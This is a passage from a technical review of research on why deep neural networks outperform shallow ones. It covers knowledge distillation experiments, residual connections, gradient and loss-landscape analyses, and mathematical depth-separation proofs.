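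That still shows that the plain deep network's accuracy doesn't require depth. But the comparison between the two architectures isn't fair, because only the shallow network learned from a teacher. A teacher can help deep networks too. Hinton and colleagues' speech network, which had eight hidden layers, classified 58.9% of slices correctly when trained on labels alone, and 60.8% when also trained on the outputs of ten networks just like it. Urban and colleagues found that students with several convolutional layers also gained from a teacher, though less than shallower ones did. With the same teacher, Ba and Caruana's deep network might well have outperformed the shallow one again.

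The remaining gap between student and teacher is also hard to interpret. Ba and Caruana blamed a shortage of unlabelled data, but the student may instead have lacked the power to copy the teacher. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) showed in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* that such a gap can appear even when the student certainly has enough power. They trained a 20-layer network to copy another network with exactly the same architecture, so the teacher's own weights were a perfect solution. The two networks agreed on only 79% of the training images after 300 passes through the data, and on 83% after 5,000.

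Stanton and colleagues then started the student at different points between random weights and the teacher's weights. The student still ended in a poor solution when it started up to a quarter of the way to the teacher's weights, but it reached almost perfect agreement with the teacher when it started from three-eighths of the way. So copying can itself be a hard optimisation problem, and a student that falls short of its teacher may still have enough capacity and data to match it.

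They also found that the most accurate student is not always the one that matches its teacher most closely. For language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports only a weak correlation between a student's performance and its agreement with the teacher. So a student can benefit from a teacher without learning the teacher's function, and good accuracy is poor evidence that a shallow network computes the same function as a deep one.

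### Was the obstacle optimisation or overfitting?

Ba and Caruana suggested several reasons why a teacher's outputs would be easier to learn from than the original labels. The teacher may correct some wrong labels. It may simplify regions where the labels follow a pattern too complicated to learn from the available data. It can spread its probability over several classes when an example is ambiguous. Its outputs also depend only on the inputs, whereas a label may depend on information missing from the inputs. One reviewer complained that nobody had tested some of these ideas, though they would have been easy to test.

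Ba and Caruana saw all of these as forms of regularisation, and their curves support that view. The shallow speech network with 8,000 units overfitted when trained on labels, even with dropout (a method that limits overfitting by randomly switching off units during training), while the copy showed little sign of overfitting. Dauphin and Bengio had found nearly the opposite, since their wide networks could not fit the training set.

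If overfitting was the obstacle, much of the teacher's benefit came from improving generalisation rather than optimisation. Ba and Caruana did not report the training loss that would settle this.

Hinton and colleagues did report training accuracy when they trained their eight-layer speech network on only 3% of its usual data. Trained on labels, the network classified 67.3% of the training slices and 44.5% of the test slices correctly. Trained on the outputs of a teacher that had been trained on all the data, it classified 65.4% and 57.0% correctly. The teacher's outputs therefore lowered training accuracy slightly and raised test accuracy a lot, as one would expect from regularisation. This network was deep, so a large benefit from a teacher does not by itself show that a network is too shallow to train well.

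Ordinary regularisation doesn't seem to be enough, however. A reviewer asked whether softening the labels would suffice, with a target of 0.95 for the correct class and the remaining 0.05 split equally among the other 182. Ba and Caruana replied that they had tried softened labels and got much worse results than with a teacher.

Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, made the same comparison on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. When the student had a tenth of the training data, blurred labels raised its accuracy by 0.4 points and a teacher that had seen all the data raised it by 25.5. With the full data, the gains were 0.5 and 2.1 points. The teacher evidently passes on information, especially about data the student hasn't seen. *Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025) found that this happens even when the teacher has memorised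 data with no structure to learn. Students trained on some of the teacher's outputs did better than chance on memorised examples they had never been shown.

There is still a case for optimisation. Xie, Schmidt and Duchi (2026), in *Two Mathematical Models of Knowledge Distillation*, argue that a teacher makes training faster and doesn't lead to a better solution. Suppose an input belongs to class 1 with probability 0.7. Its label is sometimes 1 and sometimes 0, while an ideal teacher always answers 0.7. If the student predicts $h$, the average squared error against the label $y$ splits into two parts:

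$$\mathbb{E}\big[(h-y)^2\mid x\big] = \big(h-\mathbb{E}[y\mid x]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(y\mid x)$$

The second part, 0.21 in this example, only adds noise to the gradient, and a teacher removes it. For generalised linear models, a family that includes logistic regression, Xie and colleagues proved that gradient descent with random examples reaches the same solution from labels as from a teacher, but with more random error along the way. In an experiment with small language models, those trained with a teacher needed fewer steps to reach a given loss, and the reduction was largest on text that was hard to predict.

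This may partly explain the TIMIT results, since many slices of speech are ambiguous, but it can't be the whole explanation. In the models that Xie and colleagues analysed, a student trained on labels catches up if it trains for long enough, whereas Ba and Caruana's shallow networks overfitted when they trained for longer. The linear models also have a single best solution and no hidden layer, so the proof doesn't address whether a wide shallow network gets stuck during training.

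Copying a fully trained teacher doesn't always make learning easier, either. *Progressive distillation induces an implicit curriculum* (2024) studies learning the parity of a few bits hidden among many input bits. A known lower bound on the number of examples needed to learn this from labels also applies to a student that copies only the fully trained teacher. A student that first copies a half-trained version of the teacher can learn from fewer examples, because the half-trained teacher's outputs contain useful information that the final outputs lack.

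The most critical of the five reviewers rejected the paper's premise. The reviewer wrote that the main finding was not new, because everyone already knew that one hidden layer can approximate any decision boundary. The reviewer also suggested that the real strength of deep networks might be that their hierarchical structure makes better use of limited data, in which case the answer to the paper's opening question was "none of the above". The first objection overlooks that Ba and Caruana had found a number of units that was enough for a real task. The second is harder to answer. A deep network that needs less data has a better inductive bias, and that would produce the result they saw, in which shallow networks overfit when trained on labels but do well when trained to copy a deep network.

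Another reviewer thought both datasets were small and suspected that deep networks would gain more from larger datasets. Ba and Caruana agreed that they couldn't be sure. They replied that more data might contain detail that only deep networks could learn, or might bring diminishing returns and let shallow networks catch up. They were already investigating whether a teacher could label all 80 million photographs in the larger collection and train a student without convolution.

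## 2015 to 2018: image experiments that tested the claim

Ba and Caruana's image student was about 30 times as large as the fairly weak teacher it copied, so their experiment didn't show whether a network with few layers could match a good deep one of the same size. Caruana and a new group of co-authors, led by Gregor Urban, tested this on the same photographs. In "Do Deep Convolutional Nets Really Need to be Deep and Convolutional?", they concluded that the networks do need to be both.

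### Copying a better teacher

Urban and colleagues trained 129 networks on CIFAR-10, each with eight convolutional layers. The best one classified 92.78% of photographs correctly. Averaging the logits of 16 such networks raised the accuracy to 93.8%. Ba and Caruana's ensemble, whose members had three convolutional layers, had reached 89%.

The students had 1, 3.16, 10 or 31.6 million parameters, a range that includes the sizes of the best single teachers (2.5 to 5.8 million). Some students had one to five fully connected hidden layers, and the others had one to four convolutional layers followed by a single fully connected layer. Urban and colleagues made altered copies of the original photographs by flipping, cropping and recolouring them, but added no new photographs. They recorded the ensemble's logits for each copy and trained every student on the same copies in the same order.

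To guard against bad training, Urban and colleagues ran their automatic search separately for each kind of student at each size. The search used the results so far to predict which settings to try next. The students used no dropout because it had lowered their accuracy by several points in early trials.

| Student's hidden layers | 1M parameters | 10M | 31.6M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 fully connected | 65.8% | 69.5% | 70.2% |
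| 2 fully connected | 66.2% | 73.4% | 74.3% |
| 3 fully connected | 66.8% | 73.0% | 73.9% |
| 4 fully connected | 66.7% | 71.6% | 72.0% |
| 5 fully connected | 66.4% | 71.4% | 71.5% |
| 1 convolutional + 1 fully connected | 84.5% | 87.3% | 87.7% |
| 2 convolutional + 1 fully connected | 87.9% | 90.0% | 90.3% |
| 3 convolutional + 1 fully connected | 90.7% | 91.9% | 92.3% |
| 4 convolutional + 1 fully connected | 91.3% | 92.6% | 92.6% |

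Only the network in the first row is strictly shallow, and its best accuracy is 22 points below that of the students with four convolutional layers. Most of that gap comes from convolution. At 31.6 million parameters, adding a second fully connected layer to the shallow student raised its accuracy by 4 points, while adding a convolutional layer in front instead raised it by 17.5.

A convolutional layer needs far fewer weights than a fully connected one because it uses the same small filters at every position. A layer of 100 filters, each covering 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, has 2,700 weights. A fully connected layer that computes the same outputs from a 32 by 32 photograph needs 3,072 × 102,400 weights, or about 315 million. None of the fully connected students was big enough to contain such a layer, though they might have approximated the teacher in some other way.

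The convolutional students are a better test of depth. Going from one convolutional layer to four raised accuracy by about 5 points with either 10 million or 31.6 million parameters. Adding parameters did not make up for having fewer layers, since a student with two convolutional layers and 1 million parameters slightly outperformed one with a single convolutional layer and 31.6 million.

### What the gap means for the two forms of the claim

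The strong form of the training-ease claim predicts that a better algorithm would let a shallow network match a deep one of similar size. Copying a teacher is a better algorithm than training on labels, and on speech it had been enough to match a plain deep network. Urban and colleagues could measure how much it helped on images, because they also trained convolutional networks with 10 million parameters on the original labels (often called hard targets, while the teacher's logits are soft targets):

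| Convolutional layers | Hard targets | Soft targets | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.6% | 87.3% | 2.7 |
| 2 | 88.9% | 90.0% | 1.1 |
| 3 | 91.2% | 91.9% | 0.7 |
| 4 | 91.75% | 92.6% | 0.85 |

The teacher reduced the advantage of four layers over one by roughly a quarter, from about 7.2 points to 5.3. Careful tuning did not remove the rest, which counts against the strong form of the claim for this task.

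The network with one convolutional layer gained more from soft targets than the deeper networks did, which supports the weak form. It could express a better function than the one it learned from labels, and training on labels alone seems to have limited it more than it limited the deeper networks. But the deeper networks also had less room to improve, and soft targets closed a larger share of the gap to the teacher for the network with four layers. When trained on labels, that network was about 2 points below the teacher, and soft targets closed 41% of the gap. The network with one layer was 9.2 points below, and soft targets closed only 29% of the gap.

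It is also unclear whether the gain has anything to do with optimisation. Urban and colleagues thought shallower networks gained more because the features they learn from labels don't naturally generalise well on this task. They also found that dropout hurt performance, and took this as a sign that a teacher already provides plenty of regularisation. Both explanations concern generalisation, so the results support the weak form only if "easier to train" includes learning a function that works on new examples.

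The teachers' extra layers may not have been necessary either. The student with four convolutional layers and 10 million parameters came within 0.2 points of the best single teacher, which had eight convolutional layers and 5.3 million parameters. Urban and colleagues ended their paper by asking why a network needs the extra layers when it learns from the original labels.

These results don't prove that the students with one convolutional layer lacked power, because training may have missed good weights. One reason to take that possibility seriously is that fully connected students with four or five hidden layers did worse than those with two or three, despite the same tuning. The deeper students may have lost some power, because their layers had to be narrower to keep the parameter count the same. But they may also have been harder to train. If tuning could not fix that for five layers,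 it may not have found the best weights for one layer either.

### Deeper networks with higher training error

If a more powerful network has a higher training error than a less powerful one, we can be more confident that optimisation is at fault. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) reported such a case in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*.

A trained 18-layer network can be extended to 34 layers by inserting 16 layers that each copy their input. With ReLU units, a layer does this if its weight matrix has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, because the outputs it receives from the previous layer are never negative. The 34-layer network then computes the same function as the original, so the best training error it can reach is no higher.

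Kaiming He and colleagues trained plain networks of 18 and 34 layers on ImageNet, a set of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The 34-layer network had a higher training error throughout training. It could express a solution at least as good as the 18-layer network's, but training did not find one. The same happened on CIFAR-10, where a plain network of 56 layers had a higher training error than one of 20. A plain network of 110 layers got more than 60% of the photographs wrong.

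Their remedy was the residual connection, which adds the input of a group of layers to its output:

$$y = F(x) + x$$

Here $x$ is the input and $F$ is the function that the layers compute, usually two convolutional layers with a ReLU between them. If the best thing the layers can do is copy their input, training only has to push the weights in $F$ towards zero. He and colleagues thought this would be easier than learning to copy through several non-linear layers. The connection itself adds no parameters. These are the shares of validation photographs that the networks got wrong:

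| Layers | Plain | Residual |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 27.94% | 27.88% |
| 34 | 28.54% | 25.03% |

With 18 layers the two designs performed almost equally well, although the residual network learned faster. With 34 layers the residual network was 3.5 points better, and its training error was also lower. With the residual design, which was meant to ease training, adding 16 layers improved the results instead of making them worse.

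Among plain networks of this depth, the deeper one was harder to train, which contradicts the claim that deeper networks are easier to train. The residual networks fit the claim better but don't prove it. The 34-layer residual network has more parameters than the 18-layer one and does twice as much arithmetic, so its lower training error could come from greater expressive power, easier optimisation, or both.

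Beyond some depth, optimisation also stopped being what limited accuracy. On CIFAR-10, residual networks' test error fell from 8.75% with 20 layers to 6.43% in the best run with 110. A network of 1,202 layers had a training error below 0.1%, about as low as the 110-layer network's, but a test error of 7.93%. He and colleagues attributed this to overfitting, since the larger network had 19.4 million parameters and was trained on only 50,000 photographs.

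In "Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition" (2015), Kaiming He and his colleagues doubted that vanishing gradients made their deep plain networks hard to train. All their networks used batch normalisation, which rescales the signals in each layer to a standard mean and variance, and they checked that the gradients were not vanishingly small. Training for three times as long did not help. They guessed that very deep plain networks might converge exponentially slowly, and left the reason for later work.

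A later test of simplified networks, *Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability* (2019), found the same pattern. Going from 32 to 44 layers raised the training loss from 0.13 to 0.46 in plain networks and from 0.055 to 0.083 in residual ones. The plain 44-layer networks could only train at a tenth of the learning rate used for the others, so part of their higher loss may come from taking smaller steps. Residual connections reduced the problem but did not remove it, since the loss still rose with depth.

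### Gradients that disagree

Gradients that are neither too large nor too small can still be of little use. Gradient descent averages the gradients for a batch of examples, and they mostly cancel if they point in unrelated directions. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017) showed that this happens in deep plain networks before training starts.

Their calculation follows the gradient back from the output of a ReLU network. Suppose each layer has $N$ units and random starting weights with variance $2/N$. Suppose also that each input switches on half the units in a layer, and that any two inputs have a quarter of the units switched on in common. For each layer, the variance of the gradient is multiplied by

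$$N \times \frac{2}{N} \times \frac{1}{2} = 1$$

and the covariance between the gradients for two different inputs is multiplied by

$$N \times \frac{2}{N} \times \frac{1}{4} = \frac{1}{2}$$

The gradient therefore keeps its size, but the correlation between gradients at different inputs falls to $1/2^L$ after $L$ layers. After ten layers it is below 0.001, and the gradient as a function of the input looks like random noise.

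A residual connection adds 1 to each factor, because the signal can also go straight through. The factors become 2 and 3/2, so the correlation shrinks by a quarter per layer instead of a half. With batch normalisation it shrinks much more slowly still, roughly as $1/(\beta\sqrt{L})$, where β scales the output of $F$ before the addition. With 100 layers the correlation is still about 0.1 for β = 1 and 0.7 for β = 0.1.

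To test whether this matters for training, Balduzzi and colleagues designed starting weights that avoid the problem without residual connections. Each ReLU gets a twin that receives the same signal with its sign reversed, and the next layer starts with opposite weights for the two:

$$W\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - W\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x) = Wx$$

The whole network is linear at first, so a given change in the input always changes the output by the same amount. It becomes non-linear as soon as training changes the two sets of weights differently.

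Balduzzi and colleagues trained networks of up to 198 layers on CIFAR-10. With the usual starting weights, networks without residual connections did steadily worse the deeper they were, whether or not their ReLUs had twins. With the new starting weights, the network with twinned ReLUs did about as well as a residual network.

This comparison is cleaner than the one between plain and residual networks, which may differ slightly in what they can express. These two networks have the same architecture and differ only in where training starts, so differences in expressive power can't explain the result. However, the comparison measures test accuracy, and the calculation applies only to the start of training. Balduzzi and colleagues called the effect on later training an open problem.

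### Rough and smooth loss surfaces

Li, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, looked at the end of training instead. They took the final weights $\theta^*$ of a network, chose two random directions $\delta$ and $\eta$, and plotted the loss on the plane through them:

$$f(a,b) = L(\theta^* + a\,\delta + b\,\eta)$$

"Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets" (2018) plotted how the loss changed as a network's weights moved along random directions, scaling each direction to match the size of the network's filters. Without this scaling, the loss surface of a network with large weights would look smoother than that of an equivalent network with small ones.

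For a 20-layer network without residual connections, the plot showed a smooth bowl. At 56 layers the surface was jagged, with large regions where the downhill direction did not lead towards the minimum, and at 110 layers it was worse. With residual connections, the bowls for 20 and 110 layers had almost the same width and shape. The networks with jagged surfaces also had higher training and test error.

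Li and colleagues suggested that this explains why the starting point matters. Typical starting weights give a loss below 2.5. In the networks that train well, the smooth region extends up to a loss of 4 or more, so training probably starts inside it. In the deep networks without residual connections, the region ends at a lower loss, so training probably starts outside it.

The loss surface also became smooth when Li and colleagues gave the 56-layer network two, four or eight times as many filters per layer. Extra width can therefore make a network easier to train, so easy training may not be a special benefit of depth.

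The plots show only two of the hundreds of thousands of directions in which the weights can move. Li and colleagues warned that a surface can look like a bowl in two dimensions without being one, so they checked other directions and found little downward curvature where the plots looked smooth. The plots still don't show that rough surfaces cause the failures, since something else about deep plain networks might cause both the roughness and the failures.

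### Are very deep residual networks really deep?

A residual network with 110 layers may owe its success to much shorter networks inside it. That was the argument of Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*. Consider two blocks, each with one input and one output, and let $F_1'$ and $F_2'$ be the slopes of the functions inside them. The slope of the whole is

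$$(1+F_2')(1+F_1') = 1 + F_1' + F_2' + F_2'F_1'$$

Each term corresponds to a path that goes through some blocks and skips the others. A network with $n$ blocks has $2^n$ paths. A 110-layer network has 54 blocks, so most of its paths go through about 27 of them.

Veit and colleagues measured the gradient arriving through individual paths and found that it shrinks roughly exponentially with the number of blocks in the path. They then multiplied this by the number of paths of each length and found that almost all the gradient came from paths through 5 to 17 blocks (10 to 34 layers), which make up only 0.45% of all paths.

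They then trained a new network in which each batch of examples used only 23 randomly chosen blocks, so nearly all the paths were short. Its test error was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for ordinary training, a difference that was not statistically significant. They also found that deleting any single layer from a trained 15-layer plain network reduced its accuracy to chance, while deleting a single block from the trained residual network made no noticeable difference unless the block was one of the few that shrink the image.

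If this is right, residual connections make training easier by letting a very deep network train like a collection of shallower ones, and the success of 110-layer networks is poor evidence that recognising photographs takes 110 successive steps. But the network trained on short paths still contained all 54 blocks, so the experiment doesn't show that a 34-layer network would have done as well. Littwin and Wolf (2016), in *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks*, also found that the mix starts with mostly paths shorter than half the network's depth and shifts towards longer ones during training.

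In *The Effective Depth Paradox*, Fischer and Pitts (2026) turned the idea into a measure called effective depth, the average length of the paths through a network. A plain two-layer block counts as 2, while a residual one counts as 1 because its two paths have lengths 2 and 0. They trained eight well-known convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. Accuracy soon levelled off with depth in the plain networks (11 to 19 layers) but kept rising in the residual networks (18 to 50 layers).

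The ordinary layer count and effective depth predicted accuracy almost equally well, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.93. Fischer and Pitts acknowledged that eight networks from three families are too few to distinguish between the two measures. They also used the same learning rate for every network, which may have suited some better than others.

### How few layers are enough?

A more direct test is to build a network with far fewer layers and the same number of parameters. *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) did this by putting several functions side by side in each block, so that the block computes $x + F_1(x) + \dots + F_k(x)$. All the networks in this comparison on CIFAR-10 have 1.7 million parameters:

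| Network | Layers | Functions per block | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original residual network | 110 | 1 | 6.61% |
| Improved residual network | 110 | 1 | 6.37% |
| Multi-residual network | 14 | 10 | 6.42% |
| Multi-residual network | 8 | 23 | 7.37% |

This is the kind of existence proof Urban and colleagues had hoped for, though with 14 layers instead of one or two. At this size and accuracy, the other 96 layers were unnecessary. The 14-layer network also learned from the original labels, without a teacher. Reducing it to 8 layers lowered accuracy by about one point.

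Goyal, Bochkovskiy and colleagues (2021), in *Non-deep Networks*, did something similar on ImageNet. They objected that earlier comparisons, including the one by Urban and colleagues, had only tested shallower networks whose layers form a single sequence. Their own design, ParNet, has 12 layers and splits into three parallel streams that process the image at different resolutions and merge near the end. They retrained the residual networks with their own methods to make the comparison fair:

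| Network | Layers | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParNet-S | 12 | 19 million | 75.2% |
| Residual network | 34 | 22 million | 74.1% |
| ParNet-L | 12 | 55 million | 77.7% |
| Residual network | 50 | 26 million | 77.5% |

A 12-layer ParNet beat a 34-layer residual network of about the same size. A larger ParNet matched a 50-layer residual network, but it used twice as many parameters and more than three times as much arithmetic. The largest ParNet, with 85 million parameters, reached 78.6% accuracy, a percentage point below a 101-layer residual network. It passed 80% with longer training, larger images and predictions averaged over ten crops of each image. Depth therefore seemed to reduce the number of parameters needed for higher accuracy, but these results don't show whether this was because deeper networks are more powerful or because they train better.

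Goyal and colleagues also showed how much design matters at the same depth. A wide residual network with 12 layers and 39 million parameters reached 73.5% accuracy. A ParNet with a single stream and 36 million parameters reached 75.8%, and using three streams raised that to 76.6%. Testing only the wide residual network would therefore have underestimated what 12 layers can do. Urban and colleagues' results may also underestimate what a few layers can do, because they tried only single sequences of layers.

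Part of ParNet's design exists only to help training. Each 3 by 3 pixel filter has a 1 by 1 filter in parallel with it, and after training the two merge into a single 3 by 3 filter that computes the same thing. Like Ba and Caruana's extra linear layer, the 1 by 1 filter adds nothing to what the network can express.

Convolution also proved less essential than the experiments with students suggested. In *Scaling MLPs* (2023), Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann trained networks without convolution, built from blocks with one non-linear layer and a residual connection. A network with six blocks reached 75.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 5,000 passes through altered copies of the training photographs, close to the 74.3% reached by Urban and colleagues' best fully connected student.

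Bachmann and colleagues then trained the same six-block design on 12 million other photographs before fine-tuning it on CIFAR-10, and its accuracy rose to 91.5%. A twelve-block network reached 94.2%, or 95.5% with predictions averaged over 100 random crops of each photograph, but it also had 124 million parameters instead of 74 million. The six-block design had always been capable of doing well, but it lacked a good inductive bias, and more data made up for that.

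The altered copies also helped. Without them, the network that had been shown 12 million photographs reached 69.9%, less than the network that trained on CIFAR-10 alone but used altered copies.

Urban and colleagues had thought it very unlikely that a shallow network without convolution could match a convolutional one with 100 million parameters or fewer. Bachmann and colleagues did not refute that, since even their smaller network had six non-linear layers. But their result weakens the case that a fully connected network does badly on 50,000 photographs because it lacks power. On ImageNet, which has finer distinctions between classes, their best network reached only 51.5%.

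## 2015 to 2017: proofs that deep networks can express more

When a network with few layers performs badly, training may have missed good weights, and only a proof can rule that out. Between 2015 and 2017, several researchers proved depth separations for the kinds of networks people train, not just for logic circuits. These proofs are the main support for the rival explanation that deep networks do better because they have more representational power.

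### Folding an interval

Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, gave the simplest proof. It starts from the tent map, a function of one input that two ReLU units can compute:

$$t(x) = 2\,\sigma(x) - 4\,\sigma\!\left(x-\tfrac12\right)$$

Between 0 and 1/2 only the first unit is active, and $t$ rises from 0 to 1. After 1/2 the second unit subtracts at twice the rate that the first adds, so $t$ falls back to 0 at $x=1$.

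Applying the tent map to its own output gives $t(t(x))$. As $x$ goes from 0 to 1/2, $t(x)$ rises from 0 to 1, so $t(t(x))$ traces a complete tent. As $x$ goes from 1/2 to 1, $t(x)$ falls from 1 to 0, and $t(t(x))$ traces a second tent. Each further application doubles the number of tents. After $k$ applications, the graph is a sawtooth with $2^k$ straight pieces, each running between 0 and 1.

In a network, each application takes one hidden layer of two units. Ten hidden layers, or 20 units, therefore give 1,024 pieces.

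A shallow network gains pieces much more slowly. Each ReLU unit in its hidden layer bends the graph at one value of $x$, so $n$ units give at most $n+1$ pieces. To produce the same sawtooth, a shallow network needs at least 1,023 units. With that many units it has 3,070 weights and constants, compared with 61 in the deep network. A deep network with 20 hidden layers has 40 units, and a shallow network needs more than a million to produce the same graph.

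This only shows that a smaller shallow network can't copy the sawtooth exactly. To rule out a good approximation, Telgarsky took $2^k$ evenly spaced points at which the sawtooth is alternately 0 and 1, and asked how many of them another network could classify correctly by whether its output is above 1/2. A graph with few pieces crosses the height 1/2 only a few times. Between crossings its answer stays the same while the correct answer keeps alternating, so in any stretch with three or more points it gets at least a third of them wrong. If the graph has $p$ pieces and there are $n$ points, the share of errors is at least

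$$\frac{n-4p}{3n}$$

With 1,024 points, a shallow network of 100 units has at most 101 pieces, so it gets at least 20% of the points wrong. The deep network gets them all right with 20 units.

The same counting works for networks with more layers. Adding two piecewise linear functions at most adds their numbers of pieces, but feeding one into the other can multiply them. A network with $l$ layers of $m$ ReLU units can therefore have at most $(2m)^l$ pieces. Because the number of layers is in the exponent and the width is only in the base, replacing depth with width takes many more units on this task.

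### The general theorem

A year later, Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, extended the result to any number of layers and any number of inputs. For every whole number $k \ge 1$, there is a function $f$ that a ReLU network with $2k^3+8$ layers and $3k^3+12$ units computes exactly, such that

$$\int_{[0,1]^d} |f(x)-g(x)|\,dx \;\ge\; \frac{1}{64}$$

for every ReLU network $g$ with at most $k$ layers and at most $2^k$ units. The function is again the sawtooth, applied to the first of the $d$ inputs, and the integral is the average error over all inputs between 0 and 1. Similar bounds hold for convolutional networks and for combinations of decision trees.

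As Mukherjee and Talukdar point out, this is the counterpart of the older results for circuits. But it requires enormous depth. For $k$ below 13, the deep network in the theorem has more units than the shallower one is allowed. At $k=13$, the deep network has 4,402 layers and 6,603 units, and it beats networks with up to 13 layers and 8,192 units. At $k=20$, it has 16,008 layers and 24,012 units, and it beats networks with up to 20 layers and about a million units. Zhao gives a sharper version, in which the deep network's depth grows with $k^2$ instead of $k^3$.

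The theorem also gives only one hard function for each $k$. Telgarsky showed that such functions are fairly rare, in the sense that deep networks of this size cannot fit most random labellings either. For any fixed wiring, once there are enough randomly labelled points, even the best weights almost certainly get at least a quarter of them wrong, and the number of points needed grows only polynomially with the network's size.

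### Two layers against three

In *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks*, Eldan and Shamir (2015) studied how much one extra layer helps when there are many inputs by comparing shallow networks, which have two layers of weights, with networks that have three.

The hard function is approximately radial, which means it depends only on the input's distance from the origin. A three-layer network can approximate such functions easily. Its first hidden layer approximates the square of each input, the next layer receives the sum of these squares, which is the squared distance, and the rest of the network computes the right function of that number. A two-layer network can't compute the squared distance first because it has only one hidden layer.

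The proof that two layers fail uses Fourier analysis, which writes a function as a sum of waves. Each wave can be represented as a point whose direction from the origin is the direction in which the wave travels and whose distance from the origin is the wave's frequency. A hidden unit $\sigma(w\cdot x+b)$ changes only along the direction $w$, so all its waves lie on one line through the origin. Eldan and Shamir measure error under a particular distribution of inputs, which thickens each line into a tube. A network with $m$ hidden units can therefore only produce waves inside $m$ tubes.

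A radial function treats all directions alike, so its waves are spread evenly in every direction from the origin. Far from the origin, $m$ tubes cover at most a share of about $m\,e^{-d}$ of those directions, where $d$ is the number of inputs. With 100 inputs and a billion units, that is less than one part in 10³⁴. The network therefore cannot approximate the target unless $m$ is exponentially large in $d$, provided that enough of the target's waves are high-frequency.

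To give the target function enough high-frequency content, Eldan and Shamir built it from on the order of $d^2$ thin shells around the origin, with a value of +1 on some and −1 on others. They showed that a random choice of signs gives enough on average, so at least one choice must work. A three-layer network of width on the order of $d^{19/4}$ can closely approximate this function. A two-layer network whose width is less than exponential in $d$ always has an error above some fixed constant.

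This result holds for almost any activation function and for weights of any size. However, the three-layer network is large. With 100 inputs, $d^{19/4}$ is about 3 billion units, ignoring constants.

Daniely (2017), in *Depth Separation for Neural Networks*, found a much shorter proof with a more natural distribution of inputs. The input is a pair of vectors $x$ and $x'$, each of length 1 and chosen uniformly at random, and the target is

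$$F(x,x') = \sin\!\big(\pi d^3\,\langle x,x'\rangle\big)$$

where $\langle x,x'\rangle$ is the inner product, the sum of the products of matching entries. Three layers can again do this in two stages, because

$$\langle x,x'\rangle = \sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{(x_i+x_i')^2}{2} - 1$$

One hidden layer computes the squares and the next computes the sine. Keeping the error to at most ε takes a width of $16\pi d^5/\varepsilon$. A two-layer ReLU network, which has only one hidden layer, needs at least $2^{c\,d\log d}$ units for some constant $c$, even to reach a fixed accuracy. Unlike Eldan and Shamir, Daniely had to limit the size of the weights, though the limit of $2^d$ is generous.

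### Functions built from simple parts

The separations so far concern specially built functions. Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues looked for a broad class of functions on which depth helps. In *Why and When Can Deep – but Not Shallow – Networks Avoid the Curse of Dimensionality* (2016), they studied compositional functions, which combine a few variables at a time and then combine the results, like the tree of pairwise functions.

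For smooth functions in general, the number of units needed grows exponentially with the number of variables, which is the "curse of dimensionality". A compositional function escapes it because each part has few inputs. The parts also have bounded slopes, so small errors in the lower parts cause only proportionately small errors higher up, and the network can approximate each part separately. For a function with parts $v$, each with $d_v$ inputs and $m_v$ continuous derivatives, the number of units needed for an error of ε is on the order of

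$$\sum_v \varepsilon^{-d_v/m_v}$$

The total number of variables does not appear in the exponent.

The effect appears even with two variables. Approximating $|x^2-y^2|$ to within an error of $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $\varepsilon^{-2}$ parameters if it is treated as a general function with a bounded slope, or 10,000 for an error of 0.01. Treating it as a polynomial followed by an absolute value reduces this to on the order of $\varepsilon^{-1}$, or 100.

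In a more extreme example, Poggio and colleagues raise a polynomial in two variables to the power of 1,024. A network with 11 layers and 39 units can approximate the result as closely as desired by squaring ten times, while the known shallow construction takes 2,049 units. But these sizes are only known to be sufficient. For a similar polynomial in four variables, they acknowledge that nobody had proved a smaller shallow network would fail. The general result for compositional functions doesn't rule out smaller shallow networks either, since its figure for shallow networks is a worst case over all smooth functions.

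The deep network's wiring must also contain the structure of the target. In *Function approximation by deep networks*, Mhaskar and Poggio (2019) argue that depth helps mainly because people can design a deep network to have the same structure as the target, while a shallow network can't use that knowledge. The wiring of convolutional networks suits targets that combine neighbouring pixels first. To check whether this local wiring matters more than reusing the same filters across the image, Poggio and colleagues trained two five-layer networks on CIFAR-10, one with shared filters and one with separate filters at each position. Both clearly outperformed fully connected networks with two and five layers. That supports their view that locality is the main advantage, but accuracy alone can't show that locality helps by adding expressive power.

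*Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation* (Poggio, 2025), written with the language model GPT-5, addresses whether practical functions are compositional. It argues that every function a computer can compute efficiently must be. If the number of steps in a computation is polynomial in the number of bits of precision in the inputs and outputs, the computation can be unrolled into a circuit of polynomial size in which each gate has at most three inputs. Replacing each gate with a small group of ReLU units turns the circuit into a deep network of polynomial size.

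This is a very general guarantee for deep networks, but not a depth separation. The paper calls depth a "mathematical necessity" for representing such functions efficiently, but that doesn't follow. Parity, for example, is easy to compute, and a shallow network can compute it with only one hidden unit per bit. The network in the proof may also need as many layers as the computation has steps, so the result doesn't explain why 10 or 50 layers would be enough to recognise photographs.

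### How much depends on fast oscillation

All these results concern approximation only, and gradient descent often fails to find the right weights for functions like Telgarsky's. Proofs in which training also succeeds came later. The approximation results are also worst-case, so they apply to practice only if practical targets resemble the hard functions, most of which oscillate very fast.

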